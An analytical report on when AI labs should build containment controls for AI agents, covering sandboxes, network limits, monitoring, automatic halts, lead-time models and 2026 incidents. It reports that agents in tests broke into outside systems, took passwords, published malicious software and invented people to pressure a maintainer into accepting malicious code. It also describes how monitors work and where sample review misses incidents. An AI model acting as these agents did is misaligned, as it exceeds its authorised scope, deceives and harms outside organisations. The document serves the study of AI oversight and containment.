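# When to build security controls for AI agents before the capabilities that require them arrive

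## AI agents, the controls that contain them, and the timing decision

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code terminal or an email account. An agent asked to fix a software bug reads the code, changes it, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again, perhaps for hours. Each step is an action on a real computer, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), run each new agent before anyone else does, first in training and then in tests of its capabilities.

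Unlike a written answer, an agent can delete files, send data to the wrong place or break into other people's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services during a test, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Labs limit such risks with containment controls, which are technical or organisational measures that limit what an agent can reach or do, or that detect and stop it. An agent that can find unknown security flaws in well-defended systems needs much stronger controls than one that can barely write a working program. Strong controls cost money and slow research down, and some take a long time to build, so a lab has to decide when to start on each of them without knowing when agents will gain the dangerous ability that requires it.

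### The main controls

The most familiar control is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which an agent can run programs without touching anything outside. Since the July incident, OpenAI has required stronger sandboxes for any job that runs model-written code, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The requirement also covers software that an agent's output might compromise.

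A sandbox runs on a machine with network connections. Limits on network access determine which other computers, if any, an agent can contact, to keep an agent that escapes its sandbox from reaching the open internet. OpenAI designed its newer network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service cannot, on its own, open a route to the internet or to other internal networks.

Restricted permissions and credentials give finer control over what an agent can access. An agent that needs to read one folder can read only that folder, and its passwords and digital keys expire soon or can be revoked at once. These restrictions are meant to limit the harm an agent could do, by mistake or deliberately, with its legitimate access.

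Monitoring differs from other controls because it does not itself limit what an agent can do. Software, often another AI model, examines the agent's activity as it works and raises an alarm if something looks suspicious. In the system that OpenAI described in August, lightweight detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every fragment of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators that need more computing power. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a lot of computing power for a precaution, and it is needed for as long as the monitoring is on.

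An alarm is of little use without a way to stop the agent. OpenAI's post *Control Room* describes a central system of the same name that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers and can halt the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself goes down, which engineers call failing safe, so a breakdown delays research but causes no loss of control.

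Physical and hardware security protects the buildings, the chips and, most importantly, the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the lab's other controls. *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a 2024 post from OpenAI, describes an architecture designed in part to protect the weights. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, the highest of which, Security Level 5, is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

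None of these controls depends on the agent being inclined to behave well. Alignment, which means training a model to act as its developers intend, makes a harmful attempt less likely, while containment limits what an attempt can achieve. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance of 12 November 2026 for leaders who authorise tests of AI systems' hacking abilities, reflects this distinction throughout. It covers the riskiest tests, in which an agent has tools, credentials or a network connection, or testers have turned down the model's own safeguards to see its full ability. It warns testers not to rely only on prompts or on safeguards inside the model. It also advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, grant narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, rehearse the emergency shutdown, and use what they learn from incidents in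 the next round of tests.

This advice is sound but late, since it appeared four months after OpenAI's incident. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published an account of its security changes on 1 October, after agents in one of its routine tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Much of the public writing about containing agents was published after something went wrong.

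### What one lab says it has in place

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest recent description from a frontier lab. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. EconoTimes's *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

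How much OpenAI relies on each control changes during development. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the most detailed summary. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it believes the science is not yet advanced enough for anyone to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains models offline inside three nested barriers: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers so that staff can find the gaps first.

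The strictest containment surrounds models that no customer can use. OpenAI's reasons for this, as 日本時事新聞 relayed them, are fairly convincing. A model in research has not finished its safety training. Researchers sometimes run it at a scale that ordinary users never reach; OpenAI's example is a team of 10,000 agents that it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Training also generates so many actions that no person reviews each one.

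Most of the model's isolation ends once employees start using it for their daily work. It can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, because an assistant without such access would be of little use to engineers. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. It tests the model's behaviour beforehand, partly by replaying records of past coding sessions. It then relies on filters that block dangerous requests, a reviewer program that hands risky-looking actions back to the employee, and monitoring focused on data leaving the company. After public release, OpenAI relies more on outside testing, filters, and investigations that can connect suspicious activity across several accounts. It also restricts some of the model's strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences to users it has vetted.

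This is OpenAI's own account, and EconoTimes noted that the company did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. The stopping times are still specific enough to be informative. In August, OpenAI expected staff who received a top-priority alert to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞, so most of the delay came after detection. By November, OpenAI's system paused such work automatically.

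The division into stages also sets the deadline for controls. For the most dangerous abilities, a lab needs controls before it launches a product, because the agent could first do harm on the lab's own research computers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which ties safeguards to levels of ability, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, regardless of plans for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model called Astra became the company's first to reach that level in cybersecurity in September 2026.

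### The decision

For any one control, a lab can start building now, prepare in part, or postpone. A few terms make the comparison precise.

The arrival date, T, is when a model first has the capability that makes the control necessary. The lead time, L, is the time from the decision to build the control until it works in use, which can be later than when the control first exists somewhere in the company. OpenAI was already monitoring its agents before July 2026, but it acknowledged that the monitoring did not cover every run in which a model had tools. In August, after the company had defined stronger isolation, a significant number of jobs remained paused until engineers could move them into it.

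The readiness date, R, is the start date plus the lead time. If R falls after T, the gap between them is the unprotected period:

$$R = \text{start date} + L, \qquad \text{unprotected period} = \max(0,\; R - T).$$

In an invented example, a lab is considering a new network boundary on 1 January 2027. The boundary has a lead time of nine months, and the capability that requires it will arrive on 1 December 2027. If the lab starts at once, the boundary is ready on 1 October, two months before the capability arrives. If it waits until 1 September, the boundary is ready on 1 June 2028, and the lab is unprotected for six months. The latest safe start is 1 March 2027, which is the arrival date T minus the lead time L, but the lab can work that out only if it knows T.

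Suppose the first five of the nine months are spent on design and purchasing. The lab could do that part immediately, then stop and decide in September whether to build the rest, which takes four months. The table compares the three choices under an early and a late arrival, assuming the lab goes ahead in September.

| Choice on 1 January 2027 | Control ready | Capability arrives 1 December 2027 | Capability arrives 1 December 2028 |
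|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 1 October 2027 | Ready 2 months ahead | Ready 14 months ahead |
| Prepare in part, build from 1 September | 1 January 2028 | Unprotected for 1 month | Ready 11 months ahead |
| Postpone, start on 1 September | 1 June 2028 | Unprotected for 6 months | Ready 6 months ahead |

The decision depends on cost and on what the lab may learn by September, as well as on the dates, which clearly favor starting now. By September, the capability may look years away, or the lab may have changed its computing systems so much that the boundary would no longer fit. A lab that postponed can then drop the project and lose nothing. One that prepared in part has lost the cost of a design, and one that started in January has paid nearly the full cost of a boundary it no longer wants.

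If a lab builds a control too early, it loses any money and engineering time it cannot recover, and the control slows research before anyone needs it. If the lab builds the control too late, either an uncontained agent does harm or the lab has to halt research to avoid that harm.

The second cost can take the form of exposure to the danger, or of delay if the lab stops the dangerous work until the control is ready. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, an early statement of the idea of pausing, asked companies to name risk thresholds and the matching measures in advance, and to be prepared to pause if those measures were not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, records that several labs have since written such commitments into their own policies. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of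 2026, and then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Delay also harms a company that is racing its competitors, so a promise to pause is reliable only if the lab is willing to accept that harm.

### Where the tools for the decision come from

Economists have studied a similar problem for decades. A firm is deciding when to invest in a factory or a mine. It can wait, but it cannot recover the money once spent, and it does not know what the product will sell for. The usual rule of investing if the expected benefits exceed the cost is incomplete, because investing now also gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call that chance a real option, which is the right, without the obligation, to make, delay, enlarge or abandon an investment later. The term is adapted from the financial option, a contract that gives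 its holder the right to buy or sell at a set price. A firm should commit only when the expected benefits cover the value of the real option as well as the cost of the investment.

The value of waiting to build a containment control depends on how much of the spending a lab could recover. Monitoring that takes a fifth of the computing power is expensive, but the lab can switch it off and use the computers for something else. The lab can't recover the months that engineers spend rebuilding a research network, so waiting is worth more for the rebuild than for the monitoring.

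The other body of work comes from defence, where government auditors and researchers have for many years compared the delivery dates officials promised for weapons with the dates on which the equipment worked. Like the lab, armed forces order protection that takes time to deliver, against a threat whose arrival they do not control. The simplest real-options models omit this delay by assuming that an investment starts working on the day the firm pays for it. A lab that waits until it is certain about a capability will be certain only when the capability arrives, and will then lack the control for the nine months or several years it takes to deliver. The record of late deliveries is therefore a reason to start early, to be weighed against the reasons to wait that come from the economics of irreversible spending.

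No published study appears to value a frontier lab's containment controls as real options. Such a valuation needs costs, lead times and probabilities that are mostly not public, and the labs themselves may not know some of them. Applying real-options analysis to these controls can still show which facts would favor building them earlier or later, but for now any figures used are illustrative.

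## How long security controls take to build

The lead time for a security control, L, runs until the lab has finished everything needed to make the control work. Engineers design the control and order the equipment, and builders may have to prepare a room for it. Engineers then connect the equipment to the systems that already run the lab's models and test whether the control works. The lab also needs staff on duty at all hours to respond to alarms. Planners can easily overlook this staffing because the equipment looks finished without it.

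Some of the jobs can run side by side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab wants a separate, closely watched cluster of computers for its riskiest experiments. Design takes two months. The lab can then buy the chips (8 months), fit out the room (6 months) and hire and train people to respond to alarms around the clock (11 months), all at once. A final test with everything in place takes another two months. The total is 2 + 11 + 2 = 15 months, and if the lab pays extra to get the chips in four months, the total is still 15. Only the slowest path counts:

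$$L = \max_{\text{paths}} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{path}} d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is the length of one job, and a path is a chain of jobs in which each has to wait for the one before. Project managers call the longest chain the critical path.

When a step has to wait for several parallel jobs, a schedule based on each job's average duration will be too short on average. Suppose two jobs are each equally likely, independently of the other, to take 8 or 12 months. Each takes 10 months on average, but there is a three in four chance that at least one takes 12, so the average wait for both is 11 months (¾ × 12 + ¼ × 8). With three such jobs, the average wait is 11.5 months.

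### The latest safe start

If s is the start date, a control is ready by the arrival date, T, when

$$s + L \le T, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s \le T - L.$$

If a capability will arrive on 1 December 2028, a security change that takes two months can wait until 1 October 2028, but an 18-month hardware project has to start by 1 June 2027. A building that takes three years had to be started by 1 December 2025, which has already passed. A lab that ranks its projects purely by importance can miss these start dates, because the slowest projects must start first even if they aren't the most important.

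The rule also leaves no margin for error. If a lab starts on the last possible day, it will lack protection for as many months as it underestimated L.

Cryptographers have worked with a stricter version of this rule for about a decade. A large quantum computer would break the public-key cryptography that computers now use to agree on secret keys and to prove who they are. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations need to replace this cryptography before such a machine exists, and sooner still where their data has to stay confidential for a long time. The usual form of the argument, known as Mosca's inequality, is that an organisation is in trouble if

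$$x + y > z,$$

where x is the number of years its data must stay secret, y is the number of years the replacement takes, and z is the number of years until the quantum computer arrives.

The x is there because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer exists. Suppose a company's documents must stay secret for 10 years, the migration takes 5, and the quantum computer is 12 years away. If the company starts now, it finishes in year 5. A document it sends under the old encryption just before then must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker who recorded it can read it from year 12. Everything the company sends between year 2 and year 5 has the same problem. The company would have to finish by year 2 to avoid this, so it should have started three years ago.

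For most containment controls x is roughly zero, since a switch that halts a dangerous agent is of little use until the agent is dangerous. Protection against the theft of model weights may need to be in place earlier, because a thief who copies the weights keeps them and can later train the model further or give it better tools. A model that lacks a dangerous ability when it is stolen may therefore gain it afterwards. If a year of further work could be enough, the lab needs its protection against theft a year before the arrival date, and the latest start is one year before T − L.

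### The deadlines for quantum-safe encryption

The encryption change is also a useful example of a long lead time because it is mostly a software project and governments have set deadlines for it. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order of 22 June, gives US federal agencies until 31 December 2030, about four and a half years, to protect key establishment (how two computers agree on a secret key) in their most important systems. They have until 31 December 2031, about five and a half years, to do the same for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the encryption standards, has until the end of 2027, about 18 months from the order, to complete a trial migration on a subset of its own systems.

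National security systems follow a separate schedule, under which new purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK have set milestones between 2028 and 2030, according to Coker (2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*), while Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish their transitions in 2029. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list kept by the mobile phone industry's association, GSMA, gives 2030 as Australia's date for completing the transition.

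NIST published the new algorithms in 2024, so a federal agency that meets the 2030 deadline will have taken about six years to switch once they were available. Agencies spend much of that time finding where they use the old cryptography and waiting for other people. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), the NIST guidance for the change, deals separately with network protocols, software libraries, cryptographic hardware, the infrastructure that issues digital certificates, and applications. An application generally can't switch until the library it relies on has switched, and equipment that can't be updated keeps using the old cryptography until it is replaced.

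Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, noted that MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, found vendors already shipping products with the new key exchange while signatures lagged. An agency that needs both can't finish until the signatures are ready.

All of these dates are deadlines that the people responsible may miss, not measured lead times. NIST itself wrote that the deadlines "leave little margin". The federal deadline has also moved up from 2035, Otto reported, so an agency that had sensibly planned backwards from that year lost about five years when the order came out.

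### What weapons programmes show

American weapons programmes provide the longest public record of late protective systems. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviews these programmes every year. Its 24th review, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, with more than $2.4 trillion in planned spending.

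In AI policy, "capability" usually means something the model can do, which is the threat. GAO uses the word in its defence sense, to mean the equipment that the armed forces receive, so the late capabilities it criticises correspond to late security controls at a lab.

The average expected time from the start of a programme to a first usable system has risen to just over 12 years. Of the 104 programmes, 75 are major acquisition programmes, and the average covers those with a date to report. The 43 that have delivered took an average of 132 months (11 years), and another 17 that have not yet delivered are expected to take 149 months. The two groups together average about 11.4 years, so the 12-year figure seems to reflect mainly the programmes still in development. GAO counts a system as delivered when some units have it and can operate and maintain it, so the delivery date is close to the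 readiness date.

Even the 12-year average is probably too low, because it leaves out six programmes that have not set a new delivery date, most of them because of long delays. It also leaves out cancelled programmes, which never get a delivery date. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended that the Pentagon cancel OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of development and over $7 billion.

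The most useful finding for a lab is that programmes can fall behind before their official delivery dates change. Two programmes pushed back delivery by a year or so in the latest review, down from six the year before, but another eight delayed earlier steps, such as operational testing or the decision to start full production. Some of those eight kept their delivery dates. The Navy's new Columbia-class submarine is officially six months late, although the programme estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery. GAO considers these unchanged dates optimistic and expects the 12-year average to rise.

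When a project's early stages run late but its final date stays fixed, the time usually has to come out of the last stages. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* describes a hypersonic cruise missile whose managers told auditors that "effectively zero margin" remained, even after the Air Force had cut the planned flight tests from seven to five. Cutting tests would be a bad choice for a containment control, since testing is how a lab finds out whether the control stops anything.

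Sometimes a delivery date slips as fast as time passes. Breaking Defense reported that the first 13 follow-on ships of one class of destroyer were 55 months behind schedule in the 2026 review, up from 41 months in the previous review a little over a year earlier.

The Pentagon has a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, which allows five years to build a prototype or field a system. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes GAO examined entered it with immature technology. GAO uses a nine-level readiness scale, on which a technology generally counts as mature at level 7, once a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some of the programmes started at level 3 or 4. Seven of the eight still on the route still have immature technology. A project to put new engines in the B-52 bomber began on this route and is now expected to take 14 years in total to deliver its first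 usable aircraft.

By contrast, the F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, started with mature technology and reached full production within five years. One aircraft doesn't prove much, because programmes with mature technology are often simpler in other ways. Still, it supports the auditors' recommendation that fast programmes start with proven technology and develop unproven parts separately. The Pentagon accepted that recommendation.

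### Why the schedules are wrong

GAO cites immature technology most often as the cause of delays, but there are others. The Pentagon decides what a system must do years before anyone has built it, then measures the builders against that early plan. Fourteen of 23 programmes on the fast route do not intend to field a basic version first and improve it later. GAO also found that software faults and poor test results caused some of the delays, and that a shortage of workers and frequent design changes delayed the destroyers.

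Several decades of research from the RAND Corporation supports the same conclusion. *Improving Defense Acquisition* (Wong, Younossi and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 44 RAND reports published between 1986 and 2020. One of those reports surveyed the literature since the 1960s and found three recurring reasons for delay: technical risk, starting assumptions that were hard to fulfil, and unstable funding. The remedies mentioned most often were ways to reduce technical risk, such as using proven parts, adapting an existing design or delivering in increments.

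Schedule estimates often come from people who want the project to go ahead or hope to sell it. The Army found that some technologies in a new air-defence missile were less mature than its contractors had reported. Officials were not certain why, but suggested that the contractors may have used a looser definition of maturity. A lab that asks a vendor or its own security team how close a control is to working could easily get an answer that overstates its maturity.

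One remedy is to look at how long similar projects took before considering the plan. Wong and colleagues describe a 2018 RAND method that compares a programme's proposed schedule with the actual schedules of past programmes to show whether it is aggressive. The researchers tried it on five Air Force programmes, including OCX. The method can expose a doubtful schedule, but someone still has to act on the result.

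A lab could do something similar with its own records. If its last few controls took a third longer than planned, it should treat an 18-month estimate as 24 months and start half a year earlier. But adding time to every plan won't reliably prevent delays. A 1990 RAND study of weapon schedules found no strong link between a plan's length and how well the programme kept to it, and some programmes with fairly short plans did well.

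### What carries over to a lab

No lab will need 12 years to build a sandbox. Much of the delay in defence has causes that don't apply to a company. Money reaches a Pentagon programme two years after officials first propose it, as Wong and colleagues point out, and moving that money to another purpose usually takes the approval of Congress. A lab's management can approve a security project in a week. The lab is also its own customer, and it mostly builds software rather than physical equipment such as ships.

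US Special Operations Command may be a better comparison within defence. It meets urgent needs through its own streamlined purchasing process, with small projects, early prototypes and more tolerance of technical risk. The same researchers warn that short timelines do not suit large, complex systems, and that some oversight is still necessary even when speed matters. A lab that builds its own controls in a hurry will want someone outside the team to check that they work.

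So the 12 years do not apply here, but the reasons for optimism probably do. A lab can block a network route or make passwords expire sooner with methods that engineers have used for decades. Detecting a dangerous plan in a model's internal activity is a much newer technique, so any estimate of when it will work well is less reliable. If a lab combines both kinds of work in one large project, the newer work can delay the proven controls. The lab would do better to finish the proven controls on a fixed schedule and treat the experimental ones as research that might fail.

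The encryption change is more like a lab's problem than building a warship is. In both cases the organisation has to find every place that still uses the old arrangement, and the last few take the longest. The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026 were places like these.

Labs have published little about how long their controls take to build, so any list of lead times has to mix evidence with guesswork. The estimates in the table are rough judgements for a large lab with competent engineers, based on the steps each job involves. Some of the sourced figures are deadlines, and one is an average of past results.

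| Control or comparison | Lead time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that blocks a network route | Hours to days | Estimated |
| Narrower permissions and short-lived credentials | 1 to 6 weeks | Estimated |
| Automatic pause for suspicious jobs | Under 2 months | Sourced: inferred from OpenAI's dates |
| Stronger sandboxes for every job that runs model-written code | 1 to 4 months | Estimated |
| Monitoring of every job, with staff to respond | 3 to 9 months | Estimated |
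| Separate cluster with new hardware | 12 to 18 months | Estimated |
| Trial of quantum-safe encryption on some of NIST's systems | 18 months | Sourced: deadline, White House |
| New secure building or data centre | 2 to 5 years | Estimated |
| Quantum-safe key establishment in the main federal systems | 4.5 years | Sourced: deadline, White House |
| Quantum-safe signatures in the same systems | 5.5 years | Sourced: deadline, White House |
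| Major US weapon system | 11 years | Sourced: average of 43 delivered, GAO |

The figure for the automatic pause is the time between OpenAI's slow response to the incident of 20 September 2026 and 18 November, when the company reported that the pause was working. The engineers needed less than two months if they began after the incident, but they may have begun earlier, which would make the true lead time longer.

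### How far AI shortens the work

AI agents now write software so quickly that a lab might hope to build most controls at the last minute. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner described a port of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's model.

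GitHub's project was slower and perhaps more typical. The company rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer did most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, roughly three to seven times as long.

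Both projects replaced an existing program, so the engineers could check whether the new one behaved the same way, and a rewrite that passes such tests is close to finished. A lab that builds a novel monitor has no earlier version to compare it with, and mainly needs to test whether a capable agent can get around it. Passing tests is also weaker evidence that a new control is finished, since a sandbox that passes may still have a hole that nobody has found.

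Hardware sets a firmer limit. Suppose a control has a lead time of 18 months, its steps must be done in order, and AI makes the design and integration ten times faster.

| Step | Without AI (months) | With tenfold faster design and integration (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 0.3 |
| Hardware purchase and delivery | 10 | 10 |
| Integration | 3 | 0.3 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **12.6** |

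A tenfold gain on a third of the work cuts the total by only 30%. Even if design and integration took no time at all, the lab would still wait 12 months. Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the lead time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that share becomes, the new lead time is

$$L' = L\left[(1-p) + \frac{p}{k}\right].$$

Here p is one third. With a fourfold gain, which is closer to what GitHub reported, the total is 13.5 months, less than a month longer than with a tenfold gain. If testing became ten times faster on top of that tenfold gain, the total would fall to 10.8 months, almost all of it for hardware.

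A lab that already had suitable hardware would have a lead time of 8 months without AI and 2.6 months with it. AI therefore makes it safer to put off the software part of a control, but helps much less if the lab has not ordered the hardware.

If the capability arrives on 1 December 2028, shortening the build time from 18 months to 12.6 moves the latest safe start from 1 June 2027 to about the middle of November 2027. This gives the lab more than five extra months to wait and learn, provided the arrival date doesn't change. But the AI tools that help engineers build a control also help researchers build the next model, so the capability may arrive sooner. If it arrives six months sooner, the latest safe start is the middle of May 2027, about two weeks earlier than it would have been without AI.

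## What it costs to have a control too late

A late control costs a lab either harm or halted work, and the lab may also pay extra to finish the control sooner.

Switching agents off is itself a control, and it has almost no lead time. A lab that discovers its agents can break into other companies' systems can switch the agents off the same day, even if a proper network boundary is nine months away. But a lab won't switch off agents it believes are safe, so this fallback works only once the lab has noticed the capability.

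Suppose the lab notices a months after the arrival date and only then starts building a control with lead time L. If h is the expected harm from a month of unprotected work, v is the value of a month of that work, and e is the extra cost of hurrying, the total cost of lateness is

$$C = h\,a + \min(h, v)\,L + e.$$

The first term covers the months when the lab doesn't know about the danger. The second covers the months when it knows and either carries on or stops, whichever costs less.

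As an invented example, suppose h is $30 million a month, v is $10 million a month and L is two months. A lab that notices at once stops work for two months and loses $20 million. A lab that takes three months to notice also incurs $90 million of expected harm, for a total of $110 million. In both cases, it is worth spending $6 million to build the control in one month instead of two, because that saves a month of work worth $10 million. But the net saving of $4 million is far smaller than the $90 million saved by noticing at once instead of after three months.

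The formula makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that harm builds up evenly over time, but a thief could copy a model's weights in an afternoon, and stopping the thief later would not get them back. The second is that the lab counts harm to outsiders as its own loss.

### Harm before anyone notices

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of agents acting outside their limits. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models to compare two simulated networks. According to the report, staff had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to see what the models could do at full strength. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs.

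In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

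On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The team began investigating within minutes, and ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. That was a good response time, but the agents had already been acting against real people for up to three days.

Anthropic took months to notice its own incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations.

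Unlike AISI's incidents, these did harm. In one, a model took passwords and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had happened in January, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached a real website during one of Irregular's tests.

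The table sets these delays beside OpenAI's incident of 20 September.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Found | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | 20 September | 20 September | 15 minutes | Monitors on the model's activity |
| AISI's hacking tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | General security monitoring |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three | April | 24 July | About 3 months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
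| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | 6 to 8 months | Collecting transcripts for METR |

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but in these the delays were longer where the monitoring was less direct. Anthropic found the April incident because OpenAI, a competitor, had disclosed an incident of its own, and it is hard to say when Anthropic would have looked otherwise.

Reading a sample of records afterwards is a poor substitute for watching agents as they work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. The first three incidents appeared in six of the 141,006 runs. If, for illustration, a lab had read a random 1% of those runs, its chance of picking at least one of the six would have been about 6%. A 10% sample would have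 raised the chance to 47%, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

Most unintended actions do much less damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several milder kinds, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but still had to notify each agency and brief the White House.

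### Work halted until the control exists

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident and resumed most of its evaluation work in the week of 1 October, about nine weeks after the discovery. Several of its teams worked on the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

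They tightened control of internet access, which staff must now justify for each test instead of granting by default. They also added real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Finally, they reconsidered how they design tests, on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its task. This includes checking that each challenge can be solved by the intended route, because a mistake in the instructions for some of the July runs had led the agent to conclude that the intended route would not work.

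AISI described this as a first phase, and it could resume most but not all of its tests. It had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed.

When an organisation stops testing AI models for dangerous abilities, the main harm is that it knows less about them. AISI's pause in its riskiest hacking tests covered most of September, which was a bad time to be testing less because OpenAI's Astra reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity that month. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives an example of such a test, which examined whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a medium-sized company's database. Cancelling that test would leave a lab knowing less about the danger without reducing it.

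The main consequence for the labs was delay. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Anthropic said that the tests and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, but that some training tasks still awaited human review. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on 7 August, slowed its testing and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

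These were partial halts. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says that "neither is stopping." A partial halt disrupts a lab's work much less than a full one, but the lab has to know which jobs are dangerous and be able to stop them separately. A lab that can't do this has to stop everything or nothing, and will be tempted to stop nothing.

Neither lab appears to have published how much money its pause cost. Both evidently thought, at least once the incidents were public, that the risk of continuing outweighed the value of a few weeks of the paused work.

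### Building in a hurry

Anthropic had begun a rushed security programme in early April, before the July disclosures, because its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. If each engineer costs $600,000 a year (an invented figure), 150 of them cost $7.5 million a month, not counting the value of the paused features.

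Anthropic started the programme early, and most of the teams had met its requirements by early summer. Among other things, the company's computing clusters now blocked all outgoing traffic by default. But the programme missed evaluations, most importantly the ones other companies ran, which is where all four incidents happened.

Hurried work is also more likely to have to be redone. Anthropic wanted to disclose its incidents quickly, so its July review used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agents missed the set that contained the January incident. The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as the first. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further cases as severe as the four it already knew about. The new monitor for reinforcement learning also needed a second version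 before some of the paused training could restart.

### Which controls could have waited

One can read this record as support for waiting. Within six weeks of finding its first incidents, Anthropic had built and deployed a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs. AISI made its three changes in about nine weeks. One of them, fine-grained network controls, mainly extended a method it already used in all its other evaluations. The known harm was small compared with what people fear from AI. A lab may not lose much by postponing a control like these and stopping work for a few weeks if it turns out to need one.

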